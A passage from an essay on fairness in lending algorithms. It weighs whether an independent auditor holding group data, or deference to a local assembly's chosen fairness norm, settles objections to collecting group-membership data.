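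An independent auditor could hold the group data and keep it from the lender. This might satisfy people who object only to the lender using the data, and the participant who asked the question accepted that there might be statistical reasons to collect it. But it would not satisfy a group that refuses collection altogether, perhaps because a government once used a list of its members against it.

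The localist's next step depends on which norm the assembly chose. If it chose equal true positive rates, its ban on group data conflicts with its own standard, and the auditor can ask it to give up one or the other. If it decided that fairness means ignoring group membership, the ban is consistent with its standard. The auditor would then check which facts the lender uses, but would not test for the gap between A and B. A localist has to accept that result. Someone who thinks that each group's losses count, whatever the assembly decides, will insist on measuring the gap, which means overruling the assembly.
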